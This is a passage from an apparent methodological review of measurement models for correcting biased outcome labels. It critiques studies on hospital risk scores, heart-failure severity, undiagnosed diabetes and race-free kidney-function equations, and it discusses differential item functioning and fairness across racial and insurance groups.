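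Kraus and Kern conclude that pooled models work better when the groups truly differ. Their simulations support that conclusion for this kind of group-specific model, but are a weak test of measurement models as a remedy for biased records. The loadings and intercepts were the same in both groups, so none of the three health indicators had DIF and the pooled model was correct by construction. In the second simulation, Kraus and Kern also measured error against the pooled model's latent scores instead of the true health values they had generated, which gives pooled scoring a further advantage.

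The main version of the outcome included one of the cost indicators as a fourth sign of health. This indicator has DIF as a measure of health, because the groups differ in costs even among equally healthy people. Leaving it out did not change the results, but this is little evidence that the pooled model copes well with a biased indicator. The three health indicators contain so little noise that the weighting formula gives the cost indicator less than 1% of the total weight, so its bias could hardly have mattered. Real health records are far less precise.

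The simulations leave out an obvious comparison, a multi-group model with anchors, which would have kept the real difference in health. It should have done about as well as the pooled model in these datasets, since there was almost no bias in the indicators to correct. Comparing the two models would be more interesting in data where some indicators are biased.

### Simulations that build in bias

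Zheng (2026), in *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales*, ran a simulation of this kind for an attitude survey. Half of the 1,000 simulated respondents were White and half were Black, with a true difference of 0.2 between the groups in the latent attitude. Four of the eight questions worked identically in both groups. On the other four, Black respondents needed a stronger attitude than White respondents to choose the same answer, and Zheng varied the size of this gap from 0 to 0.5.

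Over 500 repetitions of each condition, a model that used the four unbiased questions as anchors generally came closest to the true difference, even when the bias was large. A pooled model of all eight questions performed adequately when the answers were precise but got worse as they became noisier. The error from simply averaging the answers grew as the bias increased.

The average did so badly partly because Zheng calculated it from the four biased questions alone. If all loadings are 1, a bias of 0.5 changes the true difference of 0.2 to roughly −0.3 on those four questions, but only to −0.05 on all eight. Much of the anchored model's advantage therefore came from using four unbiased questions that the average left out. The model also had the right anchors, but in Zheng's real data, the chosen anchors failed a test of equal thresholds in three of the four surveys.

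Vishnubhatla, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration*, make a similar assumption in a different setting. Their example is official figures for disaster losses, which depend on how well each county collects data. They simulate an outcome that is sometimes too high by a fixed amount, and several proxies that reflect the true outcome without that bias. Neural networks first infer the underlying state from the proxies alone, then estimate the bias from the part of the recorded outcome that this state does not explain. The method then compares places whose figures seem biased with places that have a similar underlying state but whose figures seem unbiased.

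Vishnubhatla and colleagues report that this method estimates the bias accurately across a range of settings. It uses the proxies as anchors, but the networks cannot be used to check whether the proxies are suitable. If sensors were also scarcer in counties that keep poor records, the first step would include some of the bias in its estimate of the underlying state.

*Reducing Differential Item Functioning via Process Data* (2025) tries to correct biased test questions, which show differential item functioning (DIF), using records of how people worked through them. It treats DIF as the effect of a second trait that is distributed differently in the two groups. Its simulations show that the correction can work, but the method starts with an estimate of the main trait, so strong DIF can distort the correction.

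The problem is harder when there is only one label and no unbiased indicator to compare it with. In *ProbLog4Fairness*, Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues (2025) simulated datasets of 10,000 people in which the label was sometimes wrongly unfavourable for members of a disadvantaged group, as when a bank rejects applicants who would have repaid. A neural network predicted the true label, and a short logic program described how often the recorded label was wrong. Together they formed a measurement model with the recorded label as its only indicator.

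When the program contained the correct error rate, accuracy and the difference between groups came close to those of a network trained on the true labels. In a test with a true error rate of 0.3, assuming 0.3 gave the best results, and slightly wrong values did little harm. These results were less sensitive to wrong assumptions than those of the arrest simulation, although the two are not directly comparable.

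Adriaensen and colleagues also simulated groups that differed in the true outcome. Their method kept this difference, while methods that force equal rates of favourable predictions removed it along with the bias. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) found in simulations that forcing equal rates removed every measured disparity when the bias was the same fixed shift for a whole group, but it calls this result an artefact of simulating the bias that way. The other fairness constraints it tested failed however the bias was simulated, because they rely on the biased label.

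The error rate has to come from outside the training data. If the network also learns the rate, several different classifiers fit the labels equally well and some of them are biased, so Adriaensen and colleagues left that case out. They suggest checking a small sample instead, and calculate that 184 people from the disadvantaged group whose true label is favourable are enough to estimate the rate to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence.

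## Re-analyses of patient records

In hospital records, unlike in simulations, nobody knows how sick the patients really were. Two teams have fitted measurement models to the data from Obermeyer and colleagues' audit of the hospital score, and a third has modelled heart failure in another hospital system. All three judge their results on real patients by the records themselves, so how good those results look depends heavily on which records one trusts.

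### The public hospital data

The data that Obermeyer and colleagues released are synthetic. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, explain that the 48,784 rows come from synthpop, software that generates artificial records with nearly the same averages, variances and covariances as the originals. The data therefore suit a factor model, which relies mostly on those statistics. But the re-analyses miss any relationship that the software failed to copy, and their confidence intervals are calculated as if the artificial rows were real patients.

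Guerdan and colleagues used the file to see how often patients' costs did not match their number of chronic conditions. They split both measures at the 55th percentile, the hospital's threshold for involving a primary care doctor. Of the patients with many conditions, 38% had low costs, and of those with few conditions, 37% had high costs. Labelling 45% of patients "high cost" at random would have given rates of 55% and 45%, so cost is a weak indicator of illness around this threshold. When the team ran synthpop again on the synthetic data, each rate changed by only about one percentage point.

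The pattern was very different among the 452 patients already in the care programme. Only 13% of those with many conditions had low costs, while 64% of those with few conditions had high costs. The programme itself may raise spending, because nurses and doctors who watch a patient closely order more care. Enrolled patients may also differ in ways the data do not record. They make up less than 1% of the file, so they hardly affect the averages. In a larger programme, though, past decisions based on one score could noticeably change the records used to train the next one.

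### Three risk scores compared

In *Achieving Fair Inference Using Error-Prone Outcomes* (2021; preprint 2020), Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues used these data to compare a measurement model with two scores trained on cost.

The public file does not allow an exact copy of the commercial score, so the researchers ran a LASSO regression to predict that score from everything recorded in the earlier year, and kept the predictors it selected. The replica had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the original, which they considered high enough for the two to perform similarly at a cut-off. That seems generous, because if the two scores followed a joint normal distribution, only about half of the top 3% on one would be in the top 3% on the other.

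All three scores used the same predictors, which the LASSO had selected to reproduce a score trained on spending. A variable that predicted illness well but spending poorly was unlikely to be selected. This probably put the measurement model at a disadvantage, so its results are more impressive than the same results would be with predictors chosen to suit it.

The latent variable, health in the later year, had eight indicators: the number of active chronic conditions, blood pressure, glycated haemoglobin for diabetes, haematocrit for anaemia, creatinine for kidney failure, LDL cholesterol, total cost and avoidable cost. Haematocrit is the share of blood made up of red cells, and creatinine is a waste product that healthy kidneys remove. The article does not explain how the analysis handled patients with no test result on file. If it dropped them, as software for these models usually does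 by default, the results describe people with fairly good access to care.

Boeschoten and colleagues fitted the models on half of the data and calculated the scores for the other half. The first score was the replica, which did not use race. For the second, they included race when fitting a model to predict cost, then set every patient's race to Black when making predictions. They used race in the same way for the third score but predicted latent health instead of cost. To compare the scores, they regressed the number of chronic conditions on each score and race.

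| Risk score | Extra conditions of Black patients at the same score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Replica of the commercial score | 0.963 | 0.864 to 1.063 |
| Cost, with race fixed | 0.577 | 0.478 to 0.677 |
| Latent health, with race fixed | 0.051 | −0.012 to 0.113 |

Holding race fixed in the second score removed 40% of the gap. The third score, which also changed the outcome from cost to latent health, removed 95%, and the remaining gap was no longer statistically significant. Both scores assign equal values to people with equal predictors, so the third score's larger reduction comes from the change in outcome rather than from meeting this definition of fairness.

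### Which indicators differ by race

Boeschoten and colleagues then tested the indicators for DIF by adding a direct effect of race on one indicator at a time. For total cost, the estimate was 0.198 on the logarithmic scale, so costs differ by 21.9% (e^0.198 = 1.219) between Black and White patients with the same latent health (95% interval 18.7% to 25.2%).

The published article is inconsistent about which group has higher costs. The text reports higher costs for White patients, but the table note describes the estimates as the deviation of Black patients from White patients, which would mean Black patients have higher costs. The preprint has the same inconsistency.

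The text is almost certainly right. In the published version, the comparison of the three scores explicitly counts White minus Black. Obermeyer and colleagues found that, at equal numbers of conditions, spending on Black patients was lower by about 24% of average spending, which agrees with the text in direction and roughly in size. Kraus and Kern, who analysed the same data, found higher blood pressure and blood sugar in Black patients at equal risk scores. That fits the negative estimates for those two indicators if the table counts White minus Black. Readers can check this by looking at how race is coded in the archived analysis code, *vankesteren/fair_measurement v1.0* (2020).

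The table below therefore gives every estimate as White minus Black. The last column shows each estimate divided by its standard error, which was calculated from the published interval.

| Indicator | Difference at equal latent health | 95% confidence interval | Standard errors from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active chronic conditions | 0.453 | 0.364 to 0.541 | 10 |
| Blood pressure | −0.262 | −0.320 to −0.204 | 9 |
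| Glycated haemoglobin | −0.343 | −0.391 to −0.296 | 14 |
| Haematocrit | 0.250 | 0.231 to 0.268 | 26 |
| Creatinine | −0.019 | −0.025 to −0.014 | 7 |
| LDL cholesterol | −0.235 | −0.317 to −0.153 | 6 |
| Total cost (log) | 0.198 | 0.172 to 0.225 | 15 |
| Avoidable cost (log) | −0.052 | −0.096 to −0.008 | 2 |

Boeschoten and colleagues single out avoidable cost and creatinine as having little DIF, and total cost and chronic conditions as having a lot. But the indicators have different units, so the sizes of the estimates are not comparable. Dividing each estimate by its standard error gives a better guide, because the result roughly reflects how large the difference is relative to the indicator's spread. By that measure, creatinine has slightly more DIF than cholesterol, and haematocrit has by far the most.

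The intervals may be too narrow. The estimated race effect on cost is 15 standard errors from zero, and adding an effect like that would normally improve the model's fit by a chi-squared of more than 200. Adding this one improved it by 50, which is still highly significant.

At the same level of latent health, Black patients have higher blood pressure, blood sugar, creatinine, cholesterol and avoidable cost. Their haematocrit is lower, which suggests more anaemia if the variable is on its usual scale. White patients look sicker only on diagnoses and total cost, the two records that depend most on how much care a person gets. Poorer access to care for Black patients would produce this pattern, but so would bodily measurements that are higher for Black patients at equal health, and the data cannot distinguish the two explanations.

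The eight estimates also cannot all be correct. Each comes from a model that assumes the other seven indicators have no DIF, and the other rows of the table contradict that assumption. Suppose three equally good indicators have recorded gaps between the groups of −0.1, 0.5 and 0.5, and only the first is biased. Testing the first against the average of the others gives the correct shift of −0.6. Testing either of the others gives 0.3, because the average then includes the biased indicator. An unbiased indicator can therefore appear to have substantial DIF.

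### Why correcting for DIF changed little

Boeschoten and colleagues concluded that the risk scores did not need a correction for DIF to be fair, even though some indicators differed substantially by race. The reason lies in how they handled race. With a race effect δ_j on an indicator, the model is

y_j = τ_j + λ_j(γ′x + βs + ζ) + δ_j s + ε_j

Both β and δ_j multiply s, the patient's race. Adding δ_j changes how the model divides a racial difference between real illness (β) and bias in the indicator (δ_j). It hardly affects γ, the coefficients of the predictors, which come mainly from comparisons among patients of the same race. The final score fixes s at one value for everybody, so patients are ranked by γ′x alone, and the change in β, which is the correction's main effect, does not alter the ranking.

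If the score had kept race, the correction would have mattered. In the earlier example with one biased indicator out of three, it would have raised every score in group B by 0.2. A difference in loadings could also have changed the ranking by altering how much each indicator influences γ, but the team tested only for shifts in the intercepts.

### Was the unfairness removed?

According to the preprint's abstract, the latent variable model removes the unfairness detected previously. This is true when unfairness is measured by the gap in chronic conditions, but the number of chronic conditions was also one of the eight indicators of latent health. A score trained partly to predict chronic conditions will tend to do well when judged by them, even if doctors miss many diagnoses in Black patients.

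The team's own DIF estimate shows how much this could matter. At any given risk score, the recorded gap in conditions is the real gap in illness, expressed as a number of conditions, plus any bias in the count. If the count runs 0.453 too low for Black patients, as the table implies, then for the latent score

0.051 = real gap − 0.453

and the real gap is about 0.50 conditions. The same calculation gives 1.42 for the replica and 1.03 for the cost score with race fixed. The measurement model would still be the best of the three, but it would have removed 64% of the unfairness instead of 95%.

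Much of the remaining gap would come from fixing race, which hides any real difference between Black and White patients with the same predictors.

The 0.453 estimate assumes that the other seven indicators are unbiased, so 0.50 is an illustration, not a corrected result. If the count of conditions is unbiased instead, the gap is the published 0.051. If the table's note were right about the sign, White patients would be sicker by 0.40 conditions at equal scores. The claim that no unfairness remains therefore requires the count to be nearly unbiased, which the DIF estimates give some reason to doubt.

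A better test would have left chronic conditions out of the measurement model and then compared them between groups at equal scores. This would have avoided the circularity, but it would not have detected a bias shared by diagnoses and the other indicators. Boeschoten and colleagues did not report such a test.

### A second model of the same patients

Kraus and Kern's application avoids part of the problem by leaving both cost variables out of the outcome. It measures latent health with six indicators: chronic conditions, cholesterol, blood sugar, kidney function, blood pressure and anaemia. Costs appear only among the predictors, as a latent score from 13 kinds of spending in the earlier year, from dialysis to physical therapy.

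Kraus and Kern report two measures of fit. The comparative fit index is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that fits no better than treating the indicators as unrelated. The root mean square error of approximation is 0 for a perfect model. The health model scored 0.91 on the first measure and 0.042 on the second, and the pooled cost model scored 0.83 and 0.050. They call the cost model's fit acceptable, but its comparative fit index is below the usual minimum of 0.90. A single latent variable is unlikely to explain spending on both dialysis and physical therapy.

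The LASSO regression selected age, high blood pressure, kidney function, complications of diabetes, the number of chronic conditions and the pooled cost score. Together these explained 72.9% of the variation in latent health. The model explained the same share when Kraus and Kern supplied only the group-specific cost score.

| Cost score offered | Squared error, Black patients | Squared error, White patients |
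|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 1.005 | 0.5751 |
| Group-specific | 1.008 | 0.5755 |

The choice that mattered so much in the simulations made almost no difference in the hospital data. The simulated groups could differ greatly in costs, and no other predictor was related to costs. In the hospital data, average costs differed modestly between the groups, and the other predictors already contained much of the same information.

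Prediction error differs much more between the races than between the models. The squared error is 1.005 for Black patients and 0.575 for White patients, so predictions typically miss by 1.00 and 0.76 units, on a scale where latent health has a standard deviation of about 1.5. If Black patients' health varies more, the same model will make larger errors for them in both directions, so the gap does not necessarily mean that it underestimates their needs. The model could explain an equal share of the variation in each group if the variance of latent health were 1.75 times as large among Black patients, but Kraus and Kern do not give the variances. They measure error against the latent scores, so these figures leave out any bias in the indicators.

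To check calibration, Kraus and Kern plotted the risk score against each of the six indicators. Black and White patients with equal scores matched on chronic conditions, cholesterol and kidney function, but Black patients had higher blood pressure and blood sugar. Kraus and Kern also report more anaemia in White patients. If they plotted haematocrit, which seems likely given how Boeschoten and colleagues used the same data, the higher values mean that White patients had less anaemia, and Black patients would look sicker on this indicator too.

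Kraus and Kern conclude that the approach removed most of the miscalibration, although half of the indicators still showed some. Better weights for the predictors could not have fixed this. At a given score, the recorded gap on indicator j is

λ_j × (real gap in illness) + δ_j

All six gaps can be zero only if every indicator is biased by the same amount relative to its loading. When indicators have different amounts of DIF, a score that matches the groups on diagnoses will not match them on blood pressure, and the developer has to decide which indicator to rely on. The three indicators that did not match are also the three bodily measurements with the most DIF, measured in standard errors, in Boeschoten and colleagues' analysis.

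### Heart failure over several years

Neither analysis models how patients come to have records. Chiang and colleagues model this for heart failure, a chronic condition in which the heart pumps too weakly. Their model lets groups differ in how severe the disease is at the first visit, how fast it progresses, and how often equally sick patients come back.

Each patient's latent severity changes in a straight line from the first visit:

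η_t = η_0 + Rt

Here η_0 is severity at the first visit, R is the rate of progression and t is time. At each visit, the clinical features reflect severity through a factor model:

y_jt = τ_j + λ_j η_t + ε_jt

The timing of visits is also informative, because sicker patients come in more often. The model describes the rate of visits v_t as

log v_t = α + φη_t + ω_g

where φ is the effect of severity and ω_g is the difference between group g and a reference group at equal severity. The averages and spreads of η_0 and R can also differ between groups. The intercepts τ_j and loadings λ_j cannot, so the model assumes that a given severity produces the same features in everyone.

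Chiang and colleagues prove that the data determine all of these parameters. They set initial severity in the reference group to have mean 0 and variance 1, so the covariances between features determine the loadings, as in an ordinary factor model. Every other group has the same loadings and intercepts, so any difference in its average features at the first visit must come from severity. The features at later visits determine the rate of progression, and the frequency of visits then determines α, φ and ω_g.

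One step of the proof assumes that the distribution of features at later dates is known for the whole group. But hospitals record features only for the patients who come in, and those patients tend to be sicker. The fitted model allows for this by modelling visits and features together. The team's simulations showed no sign of a problem, and the correlation between true and estimated parameters averaged 0.96.

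### What happens when a model ignores the group differences

Three theorems describe the bias from ignoring each difference between groups. A model that ignores a group's tendency to arrive with more severe disease underestimates the severity of that group's members on average, given their features. It overestimates severity in groups that arrive earlier in the disease. A model also underestimates a group's severity if it ignores that the group's disease progresses faster, or that the group visits less often at the same severity.

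The first result follows from Bayes' rule. Because features reflect severity equally in all groups, knowing a patient's group g changes only the prior:

p(η_0 | y, g) / p(η_0 | y) = constant × p(η_0 | g) / p(η_0)

The theorem assumes that the ratio on the far right rises steadily with severity, meaning that the group is more over-represented among sicker patients. The left-hand side must then rise too, so knowing that a patient belongs to the group raises the estimate of severity, and a model that omits group membership gives an estimate that is too low. The result generalises Kelley's formula for shrinking scores towards a group average. Normal distributions satisfy the assumption when they differ only in their means, but not when their variances differ. The model lets each group have its own variance, so the theorem covers fewer cases than the model does.

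The result about visits is less obvious, so a small example helps. Suppose two groups are the same size, and half the patients in each have severe disease and half have mild disease. The table shows the chance of a visit in a given month and what a doctor should conclude from it.

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a visit if mild | 20% | 10% | 15% |
| Chance of a visit if severe | 80% | 60% | 70% |
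| Chance that a visitor has severe disease | 80% | 86% | 82% |
| Chance that a patient who stays away has severe disease | 20% | 31% | 26% |

Members of group B face more obstacles to care, so those who do come in are more likely to be severely ill, and staying away is weaker evidence that they are well. A pooled model underestimates how ill they are whether or not they come in.

Chiang and colleagues checked these results on simulated data by removing one group difference at a time from the model. The table gives the average error in estimated severity, measured in standard deviations of the reference group's initial severity.

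| Model | Error for the underserved group | Error for the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| Ignores initial severity | −0.89 | 1.02 |
| Ignores rate of progression | −0.04 | 0.20 |
| Ignores visit frequency | −0.37 | 0.33 |

All the errors had the predicted sign. Ignoring initial severity caused the largest errors and also lowered the correlation between true and estimated severity to about 0.72. The relative sizes of the errors depend on the randomly drawn parameter values, so they do not show which difference matters most in real hospitals. The data also came from the same equations as the full model. None of the simulations let the features reflect severity differently in the two groups, which would threaten the method most.

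A model that follows the theorems gives different estimates to two patients who have identical records but belong to different groups. Boeschoten and colleagues avoided this by holding race fixed.

### The estimates for real heart failure patients

Chiang and colleagues fitted the model to 2,942 patients treated at NewYork-Presbyterian between 2012 and 2020. All had heart failure with reduced ejection fraction, meaning the heart ejects an unusually small share of its blood with each beat. The four features were ejection fraction, systolic blood pressure, heart rate and the level of a hormone that rises when the heart is under strain.

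The fitted loadings agreed with medical knowledge, but the model predicted some features much better than others. The team fitted it to three years of each patient's data and then predicted later values. The correlations between predicted and true values were 0.51 for ejection fraction, 0.31 for the hormone, 0.24 for blood pressure and 0.03 for heart rate, so latent severity depends mainly on the first two features. The model's forecasts were better than those from a straight line or a curve fitted to each patient, but slightly worse than repeating the last recorded value. The team did not design the model mainly for forecasting.

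Black patients' initial severity was 0.22 units higher than White patients', and Asian patients' was 0.27 units higher. Chiang and colleagues convert these differences into first visits 3.0 and 3.8 years later in the course of the disease. The delays look long because the estimated progression is slow, about 0.07 units a year. That rate comes from patients in treatment. Before their first visit, patients had presumably received less treatment and may have been getting worse faster, in which case the true delays were shorter.

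Black patients also visited 10% less often than White patients with the same severity. The team had chosen patients who were likely to get most of their heart care within the one hospital system, to avoid missing visits elsewhere. If Black patients still went elsewhere more often, part of the 10% difference would reflect where they got care rather than how much they got.

The full model gave higher severity estimates for Black, Hispanic and Asian patients, and lower ones for White patients, than a version that ignored the group differences. Chiang and colleagues classed a visit as high-risk if its estimated severity was in the top quarter of all visits. The version without group differences put significantly fewer visits by Black and Hispanic patients in that category. A hospital using these estimates to assign extra care would therefore choose different patients depending on the model.

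That change is not independent evidence that the full model is more accurate, because once a model has estimated higher average severity for a group, Bayes' rule raises the estimates of its members. If the features make Black patients look sicker than equally ill White patients, the full model mistakes that bias for severity. A bias equal to 0.22 units on every feature would account for the whole difference in initial severity. The estimate for visits also depends on the features not having this bias, since a model that overestimates Black patients' severity will predict too many visits for them and overestimate the shortfall.

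### What records can establish without a measured truth

Even when indicators disagree about a group, as they do in the hospital data, they can put limits on the real difference in illness under the weak assumption that at least one of them is unbiased, without specifying which. For an unbiased indicator, the recorded gap divided by the loading equals the real gap, so the real gap must lie between the smallest and largest values of this ratio across the indicators. With equal loadings and recorded gaps of −0.1, 0.5 and 0.5, group B could be anything from 0.1 healthier to 0.5 sicker.

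Kraus and Kern compared Black and White patients with the same score. Three indicators were about the same in both groups, and blood pressure and blood sugar were higher in Black patients. If they did plot haematocrit, White patients don't look sicker on any indicator. Then, if even one of the six indicators is sound, Black patients would be at least about as sick as White patients with the same score.

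An assumption about the direction of the bias allows a stronger conclusion. If barriers to care can only make members of group B look healthier than they are, no indicator overstates their illness, and the real gap is at least as large as the largest recorded one, even if every indicator is biased. In the same example, group B would be sicker by at least 0.5. Under this assumption, Black heart failure patients' initial severity would be at least 0.22 units higher, and their visits would fall short by at least 10%, setting aside sampling error and care received elsewhere.

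The assumption suits diagnoses and bills better than bodily measurements. Missed appointments can keep a high blood pressure reading off the record, but they do not explain why recorded readings might be higher in one group than in another when both are equally healthy. Someone who knows how each measurement relates to health in each group has to judge whether such a difference could occur.

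## Studies that check the estimates against a measured truth

For a few conditions, researchers can measure the illness directly. A blood test given to everyone in a survey finds diabetes in people whom no doctor has diagnosed, and an injected tracer shows how fast someone's kidneys filter blood. These measurements are usually too slow or expensive for routine use, but researchers can use them to detect a bias that all the indicators share, which they could not detect from the indicators alone.

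If the reference r equals the latent variable plus an error that averages zero in both groups, subtracting λ_j r from each person's indicator j removes the true difference in illness between the group averages. The difference that remains is δ_j, the bias in that indicator. If cost, diagnoses and blood pressure are all 0.6 too low for group B, the calculation gives −0.6 for each. Comparing people who have the same reference value is less reliable, because errors in the reference would bring back the gap that Kelley's formula describes.

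### Diabetes with and without a diagnosis

Mikhaeil and colleagues built their diabetes model on a US government health survey that records both diagnoses and blood sugar. They used a version of the 2011–2018 data prepared for *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (2023). They trained the models on the diagnoses and checked the predictions against the blood tests.

By the estimates that Mikhaeil and colleagues used, 29% of uninsured diabetics and 16% of insured ones have no diagnosis. These figures come from Fang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Undiagnosed Diabetes in U.S. Adults*. Their measurement model explains the difference by how sick people must be before a doctor notices:

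η = γ′x + ζ

diabetes if η ≥ 0

diagnosis if η ≥ t + e

Here η is the severity of diabetes, and ζ follows a logistic distribution, so the first two lines are an ordinary logistic regression for the true disease. The threshold t is higher for uninsured people. The small positive term e varies from person to person and covers factors such as reluctance to see a doctor. The model assumes that nobody has a mistaken diagnosis.

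This model has a single indicator, the diagnosis, so setting t depends entirely on outside knowledge. Mikhaeil and colleagues started from an overall diabetes rate of 14%, or −1.8 on the log-odds scale. They calculated that this number must fall by 0.21 for the diagnosed share to drop by 16% among insured people, and by 0.38 for it to drop by 29% among uninsured people.

With a fixed threshold, the share of cases that doctors miss varies with the patient's risk. At t = 0.38, they would miss 31% of cases among people with a 1.5% risk of diabetes, but only 19% among people with a 50% risk. This difference is plausible if high-risk people tend to have more severe disease, but it is an additional assumption.

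Mikhaeil and colleagues compared the measurement model with two logistic regressions trained on diagnoses, one with insurance status as a predictor and one without. Both regressions underestimated diabetes risk, and including insurance made the underestimate worse for uninsured people. According to the screening study mentioned above, screening becomes worthwhile at a risk of 1.5%. If the thresholds are right, the regression that includes insurance would predict 1.5% only when the true risk was about 1.8% for an insured person and 2.2% for an uninsured one. The measurement model's predictions closely matched the measured rates in both groups.

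The table also includes a regression trained on the blood-test outcomes. A log score closer to zero is better. The last row is calculated from the three rows above it.

| | Diagnoses, without insurance | Diagnoses, with insurance | Measurement model | Trained on blood tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log score | −0.333 | −0.333 | −0.324 | −0.324 |
| People classified correctly | 85.8% | 85.8% | 86.2% | 86.1% |
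| Positive predictions that are correct | 57.4% | 57.3% | 58.5% | 58.9% |
| Negative predictions that are correct | 86.6% | 86.6% | 87.5% | 87.2% |
| Diabetics identified | 11% | 11% | 18% | 16% |

The gain in accuracy looks tiny because most people don't have diabetes. The figures imply a rate of 14.6%, so predicting that nobody has it would be right 85.4% of the time. The two regressions on diagnoses perform almost identically on every overall measure, so one can see the harm from adding insurance as a variable only by checking calibration separately for insured and uninsured people.

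This is the clearest success for a measurement model on real data. But the test was easier than it looks, because Fang and colleagues estimated the undiagnosed shares from the same national survey that supplied the blood tests for the check. The result shows that the right thresholds correct the predictions, but not whether a hospital could get the same benefit by using thresholds from a national survey.

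The thresholds also depend only on insurance. Fang and colleagues found that Asian Americans, like people without access to health care, had some of the highest shares of undiagnosed cases. A model without a separate threshold for Asian Americans could still underestimate their risk, and the published calibration plots can't show whether it does because they divide people only by insurance.

The term e causes a smaller problem. It averages 0.08 and applies in addition to the thresholds. If the code follows the published equations, the model assumes that doctors miss about 22% of cases among insured patients and 33% among uninsured patients, rather than 16% and 29%. That could be why the model identifies slightly more diabetics than the regression trained on blood tests.

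A screening programme needs to predict undiagnosed diabetes, because people who already have a diagnosis don't need screening. For example, consider insured and uninsured people who all have a 14% total risk of diabetes, diagnosed or not. Of those without a diagnosis, about 2.5% of the insured and 4.5% of the uninsured have diabetes. A score that treats the two groups equally on total risk would miss this difference.

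### Two markers of kidney function

Kidney function can be estimated from more than one indicator, and the estimates can be checked against a measured value. The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the volume of blood the kidneys filter each minute, adjusted for body size. Doctors usually estimate it from creatinine, which comes from muscle and builds up in the blood when filtration is slow. Cystatin C, a small protein, builds up in the same way but depends less on muscle.

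Earlier studies had found that Black participants had higher creatinine than other participants with the same measured glomerular filtration rate (GFR). This is differential item functioning (DIF) established against a reference. The standard 2009 creatinine equation therefore multiplied the GFR estimate for Black patients by 1.159. Critics objected that race is a social category, and some hospitals simply dropped the multiplier.

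Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021), in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, fitted equations that use only age, sex and the markers. These are regressions on measured GFR, so they need no latent variable. But comparing them is a direct test of whether two imperfect indicators leave a smaller gap between groups than one.

The team checked the equations on 4,050 adults from 12 studies, of whom 579 were Black. The table gives the median of measured minus estimated GFR, in millilitres per minute per 1.73 square metres of body surface. A positive number means the estimate understates kidney function.

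| Equation | Bias, Black participants | Bias, others | Gap | Estimates within 30% of measured GFR (Black, others) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine, with race | −3.7 | −0.5 | −3.2 | 85.1%, 89.5% |
| Creatinine, without race | 3.6 | −3.9 | 7.6 | 87.2%, 86.5% |
| Cystatin C, without race | −0.1 | 0.7 | −0.8 | 84.6%, 88.9% |
| Both, with race | −2.5 | −0.6 | −1.9 | 88.6%, 92.4% |
| Both, without race | 0.1 | −2.9 | 3.0 | 90.5%, 90.8% |

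Among the equations without race, adding cystatin C to creatinine cut the gap from 7.6 to 3.0. But cystatin C alone had almost no gap, so using both indicators was less fair than using cystatin C alone.

This follows from the weights. When the markers are above their normal levels, the combined equation responds to creatinine about 45% as strongly as the creatinine equation does, and to cystatin C about 59% as strongly as the cystatin C equation. Applying these percentages to the single-marker gaps gives 0.45 × 7.6 − 0.59 × 0.8, or about 3. Combining the markers diluted the bias, as in the example with one biased indicator out of three.

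Regression gives creatinine that much weight because it makes individual estimates more accurate. The combined equation had fewer large errors than either marker alone in both groups. It also left a smaller difference between the groups in the share of large errors than either marker alone. The same is not true of the bias, although Inker and colleagues conclude that the combined equation left smaller differences between the groups.

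Part of the remaining gap may not be marker bias. Black participants in the validation data had a higher average GFR than the other participants, 84.0 compared with 75.1. If a marker explained 80% of the variation in GFR within each group, Kelley's formula implies a gap of about 1.8 even with no DIF. This is far too small to explain the 7.6 gap for creatinine, but it could account for more than half of the 3.0 gap.

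A separate intercept that corrects for DIF in one set of patients may be wrong for another, as the first row of the table shows. The race multiplier removed the bias in the data used to develop the equation, but it overcorrected in the new studies and made Black participants' kidneys look healthier than they were.

The choice of marker also changes the size of the apparent health disparity. Inker and colleagues applied the equations to a national sample to estimate how many American adults have chronic kidney disease. With the creatinine equation that omits race, the estimated rate was 6.1 percentage points higher among Black adults than among others. The difference was 2.9 points with creatinine and cystatin C together, and 0.9 with cystatin C alone.

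Without measured GFR, nobody could tell which of these estimates is closest to the truth. *Evaluation of race-free eGFR equations in individuals of different ethnicity* (An, Mokwatsi and colleagues, 2025) compared the equations in 1,760 Black and 7,931 other American adults. Black participants' average estimated GFR was 5.2 lower than the others' when calculated from creatinine and 6.3 higher when calculated from cystatin C. Either marker could be biased, which is the ambiguity described in the proof about shared bias. Using both markers together gave the two groups almost equal averages, 104.1 and 103.7, but that agreement would be reassuring only if the two biases happened to cancel.

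### Newer validations

Studies published since then broadly support using both markers, though they include few people from the groups in question. Lamb, Barratt and colleagues (2026), in *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C*, measured GFR in 1,167 English adults with moderate kidney disease. Estimates from the 2021 creatinine equation were within 30% of the measured value for 88.0% of them, compared with 94.9% for the 2021 equation that uses both markers.

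The creatinine equation was less accurate for Black participants than for White ones, while the equations with cystatin C showed no detectable difference. But only 60 participants were Black, so a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected.

*Histological and clinical phenotypes of diabetic kidney disease*, another British study, found larger errors. The 2021 creatinine equation underestimated GFR by 7.6 in Black patients and overestimated it by 7.5 in South Asian patients. Comparing Black patients with everyone else, as Inker and colleagues did, would hide the overestimate in South Asian patients, which may be more dangerous because it can delay treatment.

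In *Clinical factors associated with biased estimation of glomerular filtration rate*, the median overestimate of GFR was 6 with the 2021 creatinine equation, 0 with cystatin C alone, and 3 with both markers. These figures are for all patients rather than by group, but the combination again fell between the two single markers.

The American evidence is less consistent. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* pooled 23 validations of older and newer equations among Black participants. Five of the validations found that the equation overestimated GFR and nine found that it underestimated it. The largest overestimate came from an equation that uses both markers. The size of the gap between groups evidently depends on the patients as well as the equation.

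### Errors in the reference

A reference measurement has its own errors. Lamb and colleagues note that measured GFR varies from day to day and with the laboratory method, which limits how accurate any estimate can appear. An error that is the same in every group has little effect on a fairness check. When Inker and colleagues adjusted for differences between methods of measuring GFR, the bias of the older creatinine equation shifted in both groups, but the difference in bias between the groups did not change.

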